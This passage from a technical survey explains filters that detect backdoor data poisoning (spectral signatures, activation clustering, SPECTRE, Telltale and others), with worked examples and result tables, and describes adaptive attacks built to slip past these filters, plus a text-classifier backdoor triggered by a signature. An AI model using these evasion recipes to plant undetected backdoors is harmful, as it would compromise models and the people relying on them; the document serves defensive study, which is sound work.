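Tran and colleagues' own bird example seems not to meet the condition. The poisoned planes moved the class mean by 6.2, which is $\varepsilon$ times the distance between the groups. If 500 of the 5,500 images were poisoned, the groups were about 68 apart. The top singular value for the clean birds implies a variance of about 285, and at that variance the lemma requires a distance of about 137. Yet the two groups are clearly separate in the paper's plot of the scores with 500 poisoned images.

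### An illustration in two dimensions

The poisoning rate $\varepsilon$ can determine whether the top direction finds the poison. In an invented two-dimensional example, clean and poisoned examples both have a variance of 5 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and the poison's mean is shifted by 10 along the second axis. This shift adds $100\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ to the variance along the second axis and nothing along the first.

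| Poisoned share of the class | Variance along first axis | Variance along second axis | Top direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 1.99 | first axis |
| 5% | 5 | 5.75 | second axis |
| 10% | 5 | 10 | second axis |

At 5% and 10% poison, the top direction is the second axis, and the filter finds the poison easily because the two groups are 10 standard deviations apart along it. The lemma's condition isn't met at either rate, since with $\sigma^2=5$ it requires a distance of 24.5 at 5% and 17.3 at 10%.

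When 1% of the examples are poisoned, the top direction is the first axis, along which clean and poisoned examples look the same. The filter then does no better than chance, so discarding 1.5% of the class removes about 1.5% of the poisoned examples. The poisoned examples are as far from the clean ones as before, but there are too few of them to make the second axis the direction of greatest variance, which requires a poisoned share of about 4.2%.

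The second singular vector still points to the poison at 1%. A score that added the squared projections on both directions would be around 100 for a typical poisoned example and 6 for a typical clean one, so using several singular vectors can help. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* gives a related reason for doing this on code, where the signal may not be concentrated in one direction.

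Each extra direction also adds ordinary variation among clean examples to the score, and with hundreds of directions that variation could hide the poisoned examples again.

### Activation clustering

Another approach is to split each class into two groups and check whether one looks poisoned. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) does this using the activations of the last hidden layer. (This is not the Chen team that attacked face recognition.) In the paper's experiments on handwritten digits, detection was better with this layer alone than with earlier layers included.

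Activations can have so many dimensions that the distances to near and far points become hard to tell apart, so the filter reduces each vector to ten numbers before clustering. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues found that independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose values are statistically independent, worked better for this than keeping the directions of greatest variance. This may be because the method tends to pick directions in which the data depart from a bell curve, as they do when a small group of examples lies far from the rest.

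The filter then applies two-means clustering to each class. This algorithm starts with two centres, assigns each vector to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The aim is to minimise the average squared distance between the vectors and their centres.

Splitting off the poison reduces this average by $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$, the same quantity as the spectral signature, so clustering can fail for a similar reason. In the two-dimensional example, the reduction is 0.99 at 1% poison, 4.75 at 5% and 9 at 10%. If the data follow a bell curve along the first axis, cutting the class in half there reduces the average by about 3.2. At 1%, then, two-means does better by splitting the clean examples and ignoring the poison. (This applies to the original coordinates. Independent component analysis may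 rescale them and move the crossover.)

Two-means always produces two clusters, even when a class contains no poison. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues therefore propose three ways to decide whether a cluster is suspicious.

They recommend exclusionary reclassification, in which the defender trains a new model without the cluster and uses it to classify the cluster's examples. Let $l$ be the number of examples the new model assigns to their given label, and $p$ the number it assigns to the most common other class. If $l/p$ is below a threshold, 1 by default, the cluster counts as poisoned. A model that has never seen the grey pixel paired with the label "bird" will probably classify the doctored plane as a plane. In their tests, the ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

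This test requires an extra training run and relies on poisoned examples having the wrong labels. In a clean-label attack the labels are correct, so the new model may predict them, and the test would then miss the poisoned cluster.

A test that takes less computation compares cluster sizes. Clean classes tended to split fairly evenly, with the most uneven split at 30 to 70. Poisoned classes split roughly in proportion to the share of poisoned examples. A defender who believes that at most 20% of a class is poisoned can therefore flag any cluster containing less than 20% of the class. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), which applies both methods to medical images, uses a default limit of 35%. That limit would also have flagged the clean classes that split 30 to 70, and the paper acknowledges that it doesn't eliminate false positives.

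The remaining test uses the silhouette score, which compares each example's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the other one. A score near 1 means two compact, well-separated clusters, and a score near 0 means the division is arbitrary. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, but their clean classes scored up to 0.11 and one poisoned class scored only 0.09.

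A person can also inspect a flagged cluster. In one case, a mosaic of images labelled as speed-limit signs showed stop signs with a sticker on them. For film reviews, a list of each cluster's main topic words included the trigger.

The defender can correct the labels of the poisoned examples and continue training the same model instead of discarding them. Reclassification helps identify the correct labels, because the most common class it assigns other than the current label is usually the one from which the attacker took the images. In an experiment on digits, this repair took 14 passes through the relabelled examples, while training from scratch took 80 passes through the full dataset.

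### Rescaling the data with SPECTRE

In the two-dimensional example, the filter failed at 1% poison because the clean data vary so much along the first axis. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation among the clean examples solves this. The clean data then have a variance of 1 along both axes, while the whole class has a variance of 1 along the first axis and still 1.99 along the second. The top direction is now the second axis, so the filter finds the poison. This rescaling is called whitening, and it is the basis of the filter in *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021).

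The defender doesn't know which examples are clean, so the clean covariance is unknown. Whitening with the covariance of the whole class gives every direction a variance of 1, including the one that contains the poison, so that direction no longer stands out. *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) constructs a case in which the poison lies along a direction where the clean data vary little. In that case, filtering along the ordinary top direction doesn't reduce the poisoned share of the data, and neither does filtering after ordinary whitening.

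SPECTRE therefore estimates the clean mean and covariance with a method from robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay reliable when part of the data is corrupt. The method assumes that the clean representations follow a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve. It repeatedly searches for a quadratic function of the coordinates that varies more than it would under a Gaussian, removes the most extreme points, and estimates the covariance again. In the two-dimensional example, the 1% of points that are poisoned lie about seven standard deviations from the mean along the second axis, where a Gaussian would almost never produce a point.

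The covariance step requires data with a mean of zero. The method produces this by pairing up the examples and subtracting one of each pair from the other, which cancels the unknown mean. It estimates the covariance from these differences and then estimates the mean.

In theory, this requires on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ examples in $d$ dimensions. Hayase and colleagues had 5,000 clean images per class and representations with 4,096 dimensions, so they first projected the data onto its top $k$ singular directions. Too small a $k$ may lose the direction that separates the poison, while too large a $k$ may keep directions in which the clean data are far from Gaussian. Even with $k=50$ and 5% poison, $k^2/\varepsilon^2$ is a million, so the theorem motivates this step but probably doesn't guarantee that it works on CIFAR-10.

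After whitening, SPECTRE scores each example with a quantum entropy score. Let $\tilde h_i$ be the whitened representation of example $i$ and $\tilde\Sigma$ the covariance of all the whitened data. The score is

$$\tau_i = \frac{\tilde h_i^\top Q\,\tilde h_i}{\operatorname{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\beta(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert_2-1}\right).$$

This score is a weighted average of the squared coordinates of $\tilde h_i$ along the principal directions of the whitened data. A direction with variance 1, the value expected of clean data, has weight 1, and the direction with the greatest variance has weight $e^\beta$. With $\beta=0$, all directions have equal weight, so the score is proportional to the squared length of $\tilde h_i$. As $\beta$ grows, the score approaches the squared projection on the top direction alone, as in the original spectral filter. Hayase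 and colleagues set $\beta=4$, which gives the top direction a weight of about 55.

Weighting all directions equally can fail when the poisoned examples stand out in only one direction, because clean variation in the others masks them. Scoring by the top direction alone can fail when there are many poisoned examples, because they can themselves vary widely in many directions. In one such case, the top direction was 36 degrees away from the line between the clean and poisoned means, and scoring by it alone missed 118 of 500 poisoned images. Scoring with $\beta=4$ missed none.

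SPECTRE removes the highest-scoring examples, again up to 1.5 times the assumed amount of poison. To choose $k$, it tries a range of values. For each, it removes the suspicious examples, whitens the full class using the covariance of the rest, and calculates the average score. It keeps the $k$ with the highest average, because removing the right examples should make the poison stand out most. The same comparison across classes identifies the target class, so the other classes lose no data. But SPECTRE always picks a class, even when the dataset is clean.

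Wang and colleagues later proved a bound on how much poison a simplified version of the filter leaves behind. Their paper is about federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data, but the analysis also covers ordinary training. They assume that clean and poisoned representations are both Gaussian and that, after whitening, the poisoned ones vary less than the clean ones in every direction. If the two groups are far enough apart, the poisoned share after filtering is at most a constant times $\varepsilon^m$, and $m$ can be larger when the groups are farther apart.

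As poison becomes rarer, the required distance grows much more slowly in Wang and colleagues' theorem than in Tran and colleagues' lemma. In the lemma, the distance is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so it grows 3.2-fold when the poison rate falls from 10% to 1%. In the theorem, it grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, or about 1.4-fold over the same range. The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so we can't tell from it which filter needs the smaller distance at a given rate. It also requires even more data, on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^3$ examples.

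### What the defender has to know or assume

None of the three filters needs a trusted set of clean examples, but they need different information about the attack.

| Filter | Amount of poison | Target class | Main assumption about the representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | an upper bound | not needed, but every class loses examples | the poison affects the direction of greatest variance |
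| Activation clustering | an upper bound for the size test only | not needed, because the filter tests each class | the clearest division of the class is between clean and poisoned |
| SPECTRE | an upper bound | not needed, because the filter selects one class | clean data are roughly Gaussian in the top $k$ directions |

Spectral filters need an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples to decide how many to remove. A single score cutoff can't easily replace that bound, because a high score in one class may be ordinary in another. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* replaces each spectral score with the example's percentile rank within its class, then averages that rank with a 1 if the example is in a suspicious cluster or a 0 if it isn't. The ranks are comparable across classes, but some examples rank in the top 10% even in a class with no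 poisoned data.

The filters also rely on poisoned examples being a minority of their class. The spectral score measures distance from the class mean, which is close to the clean mean only when most examples are clean. If half the class is poisoned, the signature is strongest, but both group means are equally far from the class mean, so the score doesn't separate the groups. If more than half is poisoned, the clean examples tend to have the higher scores. The size and silhouette tests likewise treat the smaller cluster as the poison.

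Spectral and clustering filters mainly assume latent separability, meaning that clean and poisoned examples lie apart in the model's representations. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that every defence needs some such assumption, because a trigger may be no different from an ordinary feature. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the trained model more likely to classify it as a cat. A dataset could also contain many cats in hats by chance, and the images and labels would not show whether someone had planted them. A filter might find planted images if their representations form a distinct group, but it would also flag an innocent group of the same kind.

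Chen, Carvalho and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker to evade their filter without control over training. The attacker would have to create poisoned examples that the victim's model represents much like clean ones, without knowing the architecture or training settings. Four years later, in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) confirmed that a wide range of existing attacks left poisoned and clean examples separable in the model's representations. They then designed new attacks that break this separability by poisoning the data alone.

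## How well do the filters work on images, and when do they fail?

The spectral filter removed nearly all the poison in its original experiments, and activation clustering did about as well on handwritten digits. Later experiments gave much worse results, some worse than chance. Attackers have learned to make poison that blends in with clean images, but the filters have also failed against some ordinary attacks.

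### Small triggers on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues tested their filter on a ResNet, a standard type of image classifier. For each attack, they took images from one class (the source class), added a small trigger and labelled them as another class. The trigger was a single pixel, an X shape or an L shape, usually with a random colour and position. They ran the filter once, retrained, and tested the new model on 1,000 triggered images from the source class.

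Each of the 18 reported attacks used 250 poisoned images, equal to 5% of the number of clean images in the target class. The filter removed all 250 in nine attacks and all but one in another four. Overall, it missed 116 of the 4,500 poisoned images, or 2.6%. After filtering, the attack's success rate was within one percentage point of a clean model's in 17 cases. In the other, it was 2.6%, compared with 1.1% for the clean model, a difference of 15 test images. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92.2% and 93.0%, although the filter discarded at least 3,500 clean images each time.

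Nearly all the misses came from attacks that had only partly worked. Twelve of the attacks succeeded at least 95% of the time before filtering, and the filter missed at most one image in each. The other six succeeded less than 90% of the time, and the filter missed 1, 7, 10, 14, 24 and 57 images, with the 57 coming from the weakest attack. Tests on a second architecture, VGG, showed a similar pattern.

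This makes sense because a model that has only partly learned the trigger amplifies it less, so the poisoned images stand out less. In these tests, the poisoned images that the filter missed were also too few to keep the backdoor working.

Scoring raw pixels didn't work even when Tran and colleagues turned off data augmentation, the random flipping and shifting of training images, so that the trigger always appeared in the same place.

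### Clustering digits and traffic signs

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues gave a digit classifier ten backdoors, so that a pattern in the corner made it read each digit as the next one up. When 10% of each class was poisoned, activation clustering correctly sorted 99.97% of the images into poisoned and clean. Clustering the raw pixels was 58.6% accurate, worse than the 90% a defender would get by flagging nothing. Its accuracy rose to 90.8% when a third of each class was poisoned, perhaps because digits vary less than photographs.

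They also tested clustering on traffic signs, where the poisoned images were stop signs with a Post-it-like trigger, labelled as speed limits. Clustering made no mistakes when 15% or 33% of the speed-limit class was poisoned. They couldn't test it at 10% or below because the model didn't learn the backdoor at those rates.

These near-perfect results all come from classes that contained a lot of poison, and mostly from a very easy dataset, so they are weak evidence of how well the filters work against an attacker who needs only a few dozen images.

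### Classes that contain several kinds of thing

Clean images in a single class can vary a great deal. If a "pets" class includes both cats and dogs, a filter might mistake the difference between them for the difference between clean and poisoned images. Both teams tested for this by merging classes before training.

Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class, pets, then tested the filter on triggered cars labelled as pets and triggered pets labelled as cars. At the lower of their two poisoning rates, the filter missed none of the cars and at most six of the pets in any run. The attack's success rate after filtering was never above 0.3%. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and added triggered 4s, 5s and 6s to it. Clustering was still 99.9% accurate.

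They suggest that this works because a model doesn't need to distinguish a 7 from an 8 when both have the same label, but does need to distinguish both from a 4, since the clean 4s have a different label. In their plot of the activations, the poisoned images lay close to the clean images of the digits they really showed, and away from the merged class.

If this explanation is right, filters should have more trouble when the poisoned images really belong to the target class, as in a clean-label attack. They should also have more trouble when the victim doesn't train the layers that produce the representation, because those layers then never learn to separate poisoned images from clean ones.

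### When the filter did worse than chance

In the hidden-trigger attack on coffeepots and deerhounds, the poisoned images are correctly labelled, and the victim usually retrains only the last layer of a public model.

Saha and colleagues tested the spectral filter against this attack on ten pairs of classes and made detection easier by specifying the target class. That class had 800 clean images and 100 poisoned ones, and the filter could discard 135 images. It found none of the poisoned images in eight pairs, and found 8 and 55 of them in the other two.

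Discarding 135 of the 900 images at random would remove 15 poisoned ones on average, and the chance of removing none would be less than one in ten million. The poisoned images in those eight pairs must therefore have had unusually low scores, meaning that they lay close to the class average along the direction the filter examined.

The frozen layers probably explain much of this. The representation presumably came from layers that had never been trained on the poison, so training had not amplified the difference between poisoned and clean images. The direction of greatest variance would then reflect ordinary differences between photographs of, say, deerhounds. As in the two-dimensional example, poison can be far from the clean images in one direction while the filter measures along another.

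Saha and colleagues report how many images the filter removed, but not how often the attack succeeded after filtering. The backdoor probably survived in most pairs, since all 100 poisoned images remained. The result may not apply to a victim who trains the whole network, though retraining more layers also weakens the attack.

### Six standard attacks under the same conditions

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested six existing attacks on CIFAR-10 in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, the retitled version of their paper on circumventing these filters. Each attack used 150 poisoned images with the target label, about 0.3% of the dataset and 3% of the target class.

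The attacks included the BadNets patch, a blended image and Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack. In two others, Dynamic and ISSBA, the trigger differs from one image to the next. In the sixth, TaCT, the trigger works only on images from one source class. In the table, the first number for each filter is its recall and the second is the attack's success rate after filtering. All numbers are averages of three runs.

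| Attack | Success before filtering | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.9% | 98%, 1.3% | 100%, 1.1% | 100%, 0.8% |
| Blended image | 89.0% | 54%, 58.6% | 0%, 87.8% | 96%, 5.7% |
| ISSBA | 95.3% | 64%, 1.1% | 0%, 95.3% | 100%, 1.0% |
| Dynamic | 97.5% | 88%, 72.4% | 31%, 69.7% | 99.8%, 7.7% |
| Clean-label | 93.6% | 94%, 40.8% | 33%, 62.2% | 100%, 1.6% |
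| TaCT | 96.5% | 63%, 96.4% | 33%, 65.2% | 100%, 1.7% |

SPECTRE, the filter that rescales the data before scoring it, removed at least 96% of the poison in every attack and discarded 0.2% of the clean images. The original spectral filter stopped the patch and ISSBA attacks but left a working backdoor in the other four.

Activation clustering reliably stopped only the patch attack. Three of its recall figures are close to a third, which suggests it caught nearly all the poison in one run and none in the other two. Against the blended image and ISSBA, it flagged no images, clean or poisoned. So it may have failed to recognize suspicious clusters, even if the clusters were reasonable.

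Similar recall could lead to very different outcomes. The spectral filter removed about 63% of the poison in both ISSBA and TaCT, leaving around 55 images. The ISSBA backdoor disappeared, while TaCT's success rate hardly changed. In the clean-label attack, an average of only eight poisoned images remained, yet the attack still succeeded 41% of the time. (One bad run out of three could account for much of that.)

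When Qi and colleagues plotted the representations, even the clean-label poisoned images formed their own group, although they show the same kind of object as the rest of the class. So a trigger alone can be enough to set poisoned images apart when the victim trains the whole network.

### Attacks that suppress the separation

Qi and colleagues suggested two reasons why poisoned images separate so consistently from clean ones. The model may need a very strong response to the trigger to override everything else in the image. It may also learn the trigger as a shortcut unrelated to its main task, in which case it need not represent a triggered plane and an ordinary bird alike.

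Their attack works against both tendencies by adding the trigger to two sets of images. The payload images have the target label and install the backdoor. The regularisation images have the same kind of trigger but keep their correct labels. If $\eta$ is the share of triggered images in the second set, an image with true label $y$ gets the label

$$\begin{cases} \text{target} & \text{with probability } 1-\eta,\\ y & \text{with probability } \eta. \end{cases}$$

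Suppose the target class is "bird". Some plane images with the trigger are labelled "bird" and others "plane", so the trigger alone no longer determines the label. The model has to combine the trigger with other details of the image to fit both sets. Qi and colleagues expected the representations of poisoned images to therefore reflect both trigger and content, which would bring them closer to those of clean images.

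The correctly labelled images also weaken the backdoor, since they teach the model that an image with the trigger may still belong to the class it appears to show. The attacker therefore uses weaker triggers in training than at test time, so that the full trigger can override what the model learned from these regularisation images. Chen, Liu and colleagues had also used faint triggers in training, but to hide the poison from people. In the newer attack, the weak triggers also vary from image to image, which should stop the poisoned images from forming a tight cluster.

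Qi and colleagues built two versions of the attack:

- **Adaptive-Blend** divides a blended trigger image into 16 pieces and adds a random half of them to each poisoned image, at a strength of 0.15. At test time, the attacker uses the whole trigger at 0.2. There are as many regularisation images as payload images.
- **Adaptive-Patch** adds one of four faint patches to each poisoned image. At test time, the attacker uses two of the patches together at full strength. There are twice as many regularisation images as payload images.

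Both attacks used 150 payload images. Qi and colleagues also tested SCAn, a filter that models each representation as a class identity plus ordinary variation and flags classes that seem to contain two identities.

| Filter | Adaptive-Blend: recall | Adaptive-Blend: success after filtering | Adaptive-Patch: recall | Adaptive-Patch: success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.5% | – | 97.5% |
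| Spectral signatures | 13.3% | 62.0% | 10.0% | 93.1% |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 76.0% | 0% | 97.5% |
| SCAn | 0% | 78.2% | 0% | 97.5% |
| SPECTRE | 6.9% | 69.0% | 0% | 94.8% |

None of the filters stopped either attack. The spectral filter did slightly better than chance, discarding 4.5% of the clean images and 10–13% of the payload. SPECTRE caught almost none of the payload, although it had caught nearly all of it in the standard attacks.

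The attack depends on both the regularisation images and the use of a partial trigger in training. Without regularisation images, SPECTRE removed 67% of the Adaptive-Blend payload, and the attack's success rate fell to 9.1%. With 50 regularisation images it removed 45%, and with 200 it removed none. When the attacker kept the regularisation images but used the full trigger in both training and testing, the attack succeeded only 52% of the time, even before filtering.

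Using fewer poisoned images isn't enough by itself to evade the filters. When Qi and colleagues reduced an ordinary blended attack to 50 images, SPECTRE still removed 84% of them. But the adaptive attacks became much easier to detect with 1,000 payload images, so they need a fairly small amount of poison to avoid detection.

Making the Adaptive-Blend attack stealthier also weakens its backdoor. As the number of regularisation images rose from 0 to 450, its success rate before filtering fell from 89% to 56.5%. The loss was much smaller for Adaptive-Patch, which succeeded 97.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the ordinary patch.

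Two successful attacks show that latent separability isn't guaranteed, even when the attacker controls only data. But some difference between clean and poisoned representations remained when Qi and colleagues used knowledge of which images were poisoned to find the best linear boundary between them. A defender doesn't have this knowledge, but a better filter might find the difference without it. Attackers who control training have removed the difference completely, and Qi and colleagues leave open whether poisoned data alone could do so.

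### Is a trigger any different from an ordinary feature?

The hats that Khaddaj and colleagues pasted onto cats illustrate a more general objection to filters. In their other example, which involves no attacker, a model trained on the unaltered ImageNet dataset tends to answer "tennis ball" when someone adds a tennis ball to a picture of something else. Earlier work also found that adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 image makes a model more likely to answer "deer".

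As in the example of the cats in hats, the same dataset could arise with or without an attack. A filter that uses only the dataset must produce the same result in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

This reasoning seems sound. Khaddaj and colleagues identify four assumptions that existing defences rely on and a way for each to fail:

- The poison is separate in representation space. The adaptive attacks violate this.
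- The trigger has a certain form, such as a small size. A hat need not have that form.
- Poisoned examples don't improve the model's accuracy on clean ones. Some clean-label examples may do so.
- Common features are enough to classify clean data well, so the model can do without any small group of examples. Real datasets contain rare features that matter, so this approach can guarantee protection only against a small number of poisoned examples.

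The argument is less worrying for many of the attacks tested, because it assumes that the defender knows nothing about what natural images are like. Anyone who noticed 250 planes labelled "bird", all with a grey pixel in the same place, would suspect an attack. The argument is stronger when the labels are correct and the trigger is something a photographer might have captured.

A false alarm may not always be a mistake. If adding a hat to any picture makes the model label it "cat", the model has a weakness whether or not someone planted it. The tennis ball is a less convincing example, because a picture with a tennis ball pasted into it does contain a tennis ball. But deleting every image with an unusual feature will also make the model worse at recognising legitimate images with that feature.

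### Looking for the strongest feature

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, which ties the assumption to the attack's success. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor, and a defender would have no reason to worry more about the trigger than about that feature.

To define strength, they consider training a model on a random subset of the data. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average output on held-out examples with feature $\phi$ when the subset contains exactly $k$ examples with that feature. The output here measures how strongly the model favours the example's label. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more example:

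$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k).$$

A rare dog breed is a strong feature because one more photograph of it helps the model a lot with that breed, while adding a photograph with some sky in it changes very little.

If $p$ training examples have the trigger and each subset contains a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, a typical subset has $\alpha p$ triggered examples. The assumption is that, at $k=\alpha p$, the trigger is stronger by some margin $\delta$ than any other feature that $p$ examples share.

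Khaddaj and colleagues justify this by pointing out that a successful attack must raise the output from a low value at $k=0$ to a high one at $k=p$, so the increase must be steep somewhere. But it may be steep at a different $k$ from the one the method examines. This happened in one of their eight experiments, where 5% of the dataset was poisoned. Random halves of the data contained so much poison that adding more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero.

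A random poisoned image had a higher estimated trigger strength than a random clean one 61% of the time, where chance is 50%. Using subsets with 30% of the data instead of half raised this to 99%. They found this solution by inspecting the poisoned images' outputs, which a defender couldn't do without already knowing which images were poisoned.

To turn the assumption into a filter, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models for each experiment, each on a random subset $S'$. From the results they estimated how much every training example $i$ affects the output on every other example $z$, using the approximation

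$$\mathbb{E}[f(z;S')] \approx \sum_{i\in S'} w_{z,i}.$$

Here $f(z;S')$ is the output on $z$ of a model trained on $S'$, and a large weight $w_{z,i}$ means that including example $i$ helps the model predict $z$'s label. Poisoned images should have large weights for each other, because training on any one of them helps the model learn the trigger they share. The filter therefore corrects for each example's average effect, then searches for the group of examples whose weights for each other have the largest total.

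Finding the best group exactly is computationally infeasible. The filter instead starts from a random group and keeps swapping examples in and out as long as the total increases. It repeats this 1,000 times for each of several group sizes, scores each example by how often it ends up in the group, and discards the 10% with the highest scores. (In the experiment with too much poison, it discarded 20%.)

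Khaddaj and colleagues compared this filter with several others on CIFAR-10. They measured how often the retrained model classified triggered images correctly, so a higher number means a better defence. A model without a backdoor would score about 86%. The paper defines its poisoning rates as shares of the whole dataset.

| Labels of the poisoned images | Stated rate | No filter | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Spectral signatures | ISPL | Strongest feature |
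|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1.5% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 31% | 86% | 85% |
| Wrong | 5% | 13% | 13% | – | 14% | 86% | 83% |
| Wrong | 1.5% | 50% | 49% | 45% | 78% | 86% | 84% |
| Wrong | 5% | 11% | 11% | – | 13% | 85% | 84% |
| Correct | 1.5% | 76% | 83% | 81% | 85% | 86% | 84% |
| Correct | 5% | 42% | 51% | 51% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| Correct, images not perturbed | 5% | 72% | 73% | 77% | 83% | 82% | 84% |
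| Correct, images not perturbed | 10% | 52% | 57% | 52% | 72% | 71% | 85% |

The new filter worked in all eight experiments, and an older method, inverse self-paced learning (ISPL), worked in seven. Like the new filter, ISPL judges examples by their effect on the model's behaviour instead of by their representations. It did slightly better than the new filter in six experiments and clearly worse only in the last. The new filter reduced accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points, and training 100,000 models for it is hardly practical when the network is large.

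The poor results of the representation filters are more surprising. SPECTRE and activation clustering did nothing against a standard attack with wrong labels, although Qi and colleagues found that both removed all the poison from a patch attack. The amount of poison may be part of the reason. Poisoning 1.5% of the dataset means 750 images, five times as many as in Qi and colleagues' test, and at 5% the poison would make up about a third of the target class. The networks and triggers also differed, and Khaddaj and colleagues wrote their own version of the spectral filter. Results for a filter also need some caution when they come from a paper that uses it as a baseline for a rival method.

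The eight experiments don't include the adaptive attacks, which might exploit a gap in the assumption. The definition of strength uses training examples, and in an adaptive attack these examples contain only weak triggers and many have correct labels. The attacker then uses a stronger trigger at test time than any in the training data. A feature that the filter measures as fairly weak could therefore make an effective backdoor.

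### Changing the training to expose the poison

Another response is to train a model specifically to make poisoned examples easier to detect. Two methods from 2023 do this, both using a small set of images the defender knows to be clean.

Confusion Training mixes the suspect data with trusted images whose labels are random. For example, a trusted image of a bird might be labelled "truck". These random labels contradict what the model learns from the clean data and prevent it from fitting that data. The trusted images don't contain the trigger, so their labels don't contradict the link between the trigger and the target. Examples whose labels the model can still learn are therefore suspicious.

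ASSET uses one step to reduce the model's loss on the trusted images and another to increase its loss on the whole suspect dataset. The two steps largely cancel out for clean images, but poisoned images are affected mainly by the second, so they end up with a high loss.

Gao, Peng and colleagues, in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, presented at a security conference in February 2025, criticise both methods and propose one that needs no trusted images. Their filter, Telltale, records each example's loss throughout an ordinary training run. The idea is that the model learns the main task and the backdoor differently, so the losses of clean and poisoned examples should fluctuate in different ways. The filter has five steps:

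1. Train a model on the suspect data and record every example's loss after each pass through it.
2. Discard the part of the record before training levels off.
3. Compress each remaining series of losses with a small neural network.
4. Apply a Fourier transform, which describes the series as a sum of waves, and keep the amplitude and phase of each wave.
5. Group the results with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that looks for dense regions and doesn't need to know the number of clusters in advance.

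Unlike two-means clustering, the last step doesn't force the data into two groups. When Gao and colleagues used two-means instead, Telltale flagged 51% of the images in a clean dataset. Step 2 raised Telltale's recall on a patch attack from 90% with the full record to 99.9% with the shortened one.

Gao and colleagues attribute much of the filter's success to the Fourier transform. Without it, recall fell to 83% and the false positive rate rose to 40%. But a Fourier transform alone multiplies all the distances between series by the same constant, so it can't make two groups easier to separate. The improvement must come from treating amplitude and phase as separate coordinates, or from the change of scale. DBSCAN counts neighbours within a fixed radius, so if Gao and colleagues kept the same radius when they removed the transform, the comparison exaggerates the transform's benefit.

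### How Telltale compares

Gao and colleagues compared the three methods on two difficult attacks and on clean data. Narcissus is a clean-label attack with a trigger optimised to resemble real features of the target class. It needs to poison only 0.05% of the dataset, or 25 CIFAR-10 images. The partial backdoor works only on images from one source class, because the attacker adds the trigger to images from other classes with their correct labels. Each cell gives the recall, then the false positive rate (the share of clean images flagged).

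| Test | ASSET | Confusion Training | Telltale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 90.7%, 1.5% | 12.0%, 8.3% | 95.5%, 0.6% |
| Partial backdoor | 73.4%, 37.5% | 96.8%, 2.4% | 97.6%, 0.5% |
| No poison | –, 37.0% | –, 6.6% | –, 1.2% |

Confusion Training missed most of the Narcissus images, possibly because the trigger resembles real features, so the random labels contradict the trigger as well as those features. ASSET worked on Narcissus but not on the partial backdoor. Gao and colleagues have a rival method, but they say that the Narcissus results for both methods agree with earlier reports, which makes the results more credible.

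The most serious criticism of ASSET is that it would discard more than a third of a clean dataset, and most datasets that a company buys or collects probably contain no backdoor. It could also lead the company to accuse honest contributors of an attack. Telltale flagged 1.2% of a clean copy of CIFAR-10, or about 600 images, a much smaller loss that could still raise a false alarm.

Gao and colleagues claim a recall of at least 95.52% and a false positive rate of at most 0.61% in all their evaluations, but some of their own results fall slightly outside these limits. Recall was 94.65% on recordings of spoken digits and 95.44% on one text dataset, and the false positive rate on clean CIFAR-10 was 1.24%. The 95.52% figure comes from the Narcissus test, where a single image changes recall by four percentage points.

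The partial backdoor test most resembles Qi and colleagues' adaptive attacks, since both add triggered images with correct labels. Telltale's recall of over 97% suggests that such images alone don't defeat it. But the test used the same trigger in training and at test time, and Qi and colleagues found that weak, varied training triggers were essential to their attack.

Telltale missed about 3% of the poisoned images in two attacks with nearly invisible triggers, ISSBA and WaNet (which slightly warps the image). Gao and colleagues examined the 81 missed images and found that the backdoored model didn't assign 49 of them to the target class. The model had not fully learned the trigger in these 49 images, as was also the case for much of the poison that escaped the spectral filter in Tran and colleagues' tests.

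## Do the filters work on text classifiers?

The first test of a poisoned-data filter on text gave a perfect result, but the same filter did much worse in later tests with harder triggers and larger models. The later tests also suggest that poisoned and clean text are usually separate in a model's representations, and that the hard part is telling which group is poisoned.

### A first test on film reviews

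Chen, Carvalho and colleagues tried activation clustering on film reviews in the same paper as their tests on digits and traffic signs. They used a small convolutional network that classifies Rotten Tomatoes reviews as positive or negative. They added the signature "travelerthehorse" to the end of some positive reviews, labelled them negative and put them in the training set. The trained model then classified positive reviews as negative whenever they carried the signature.

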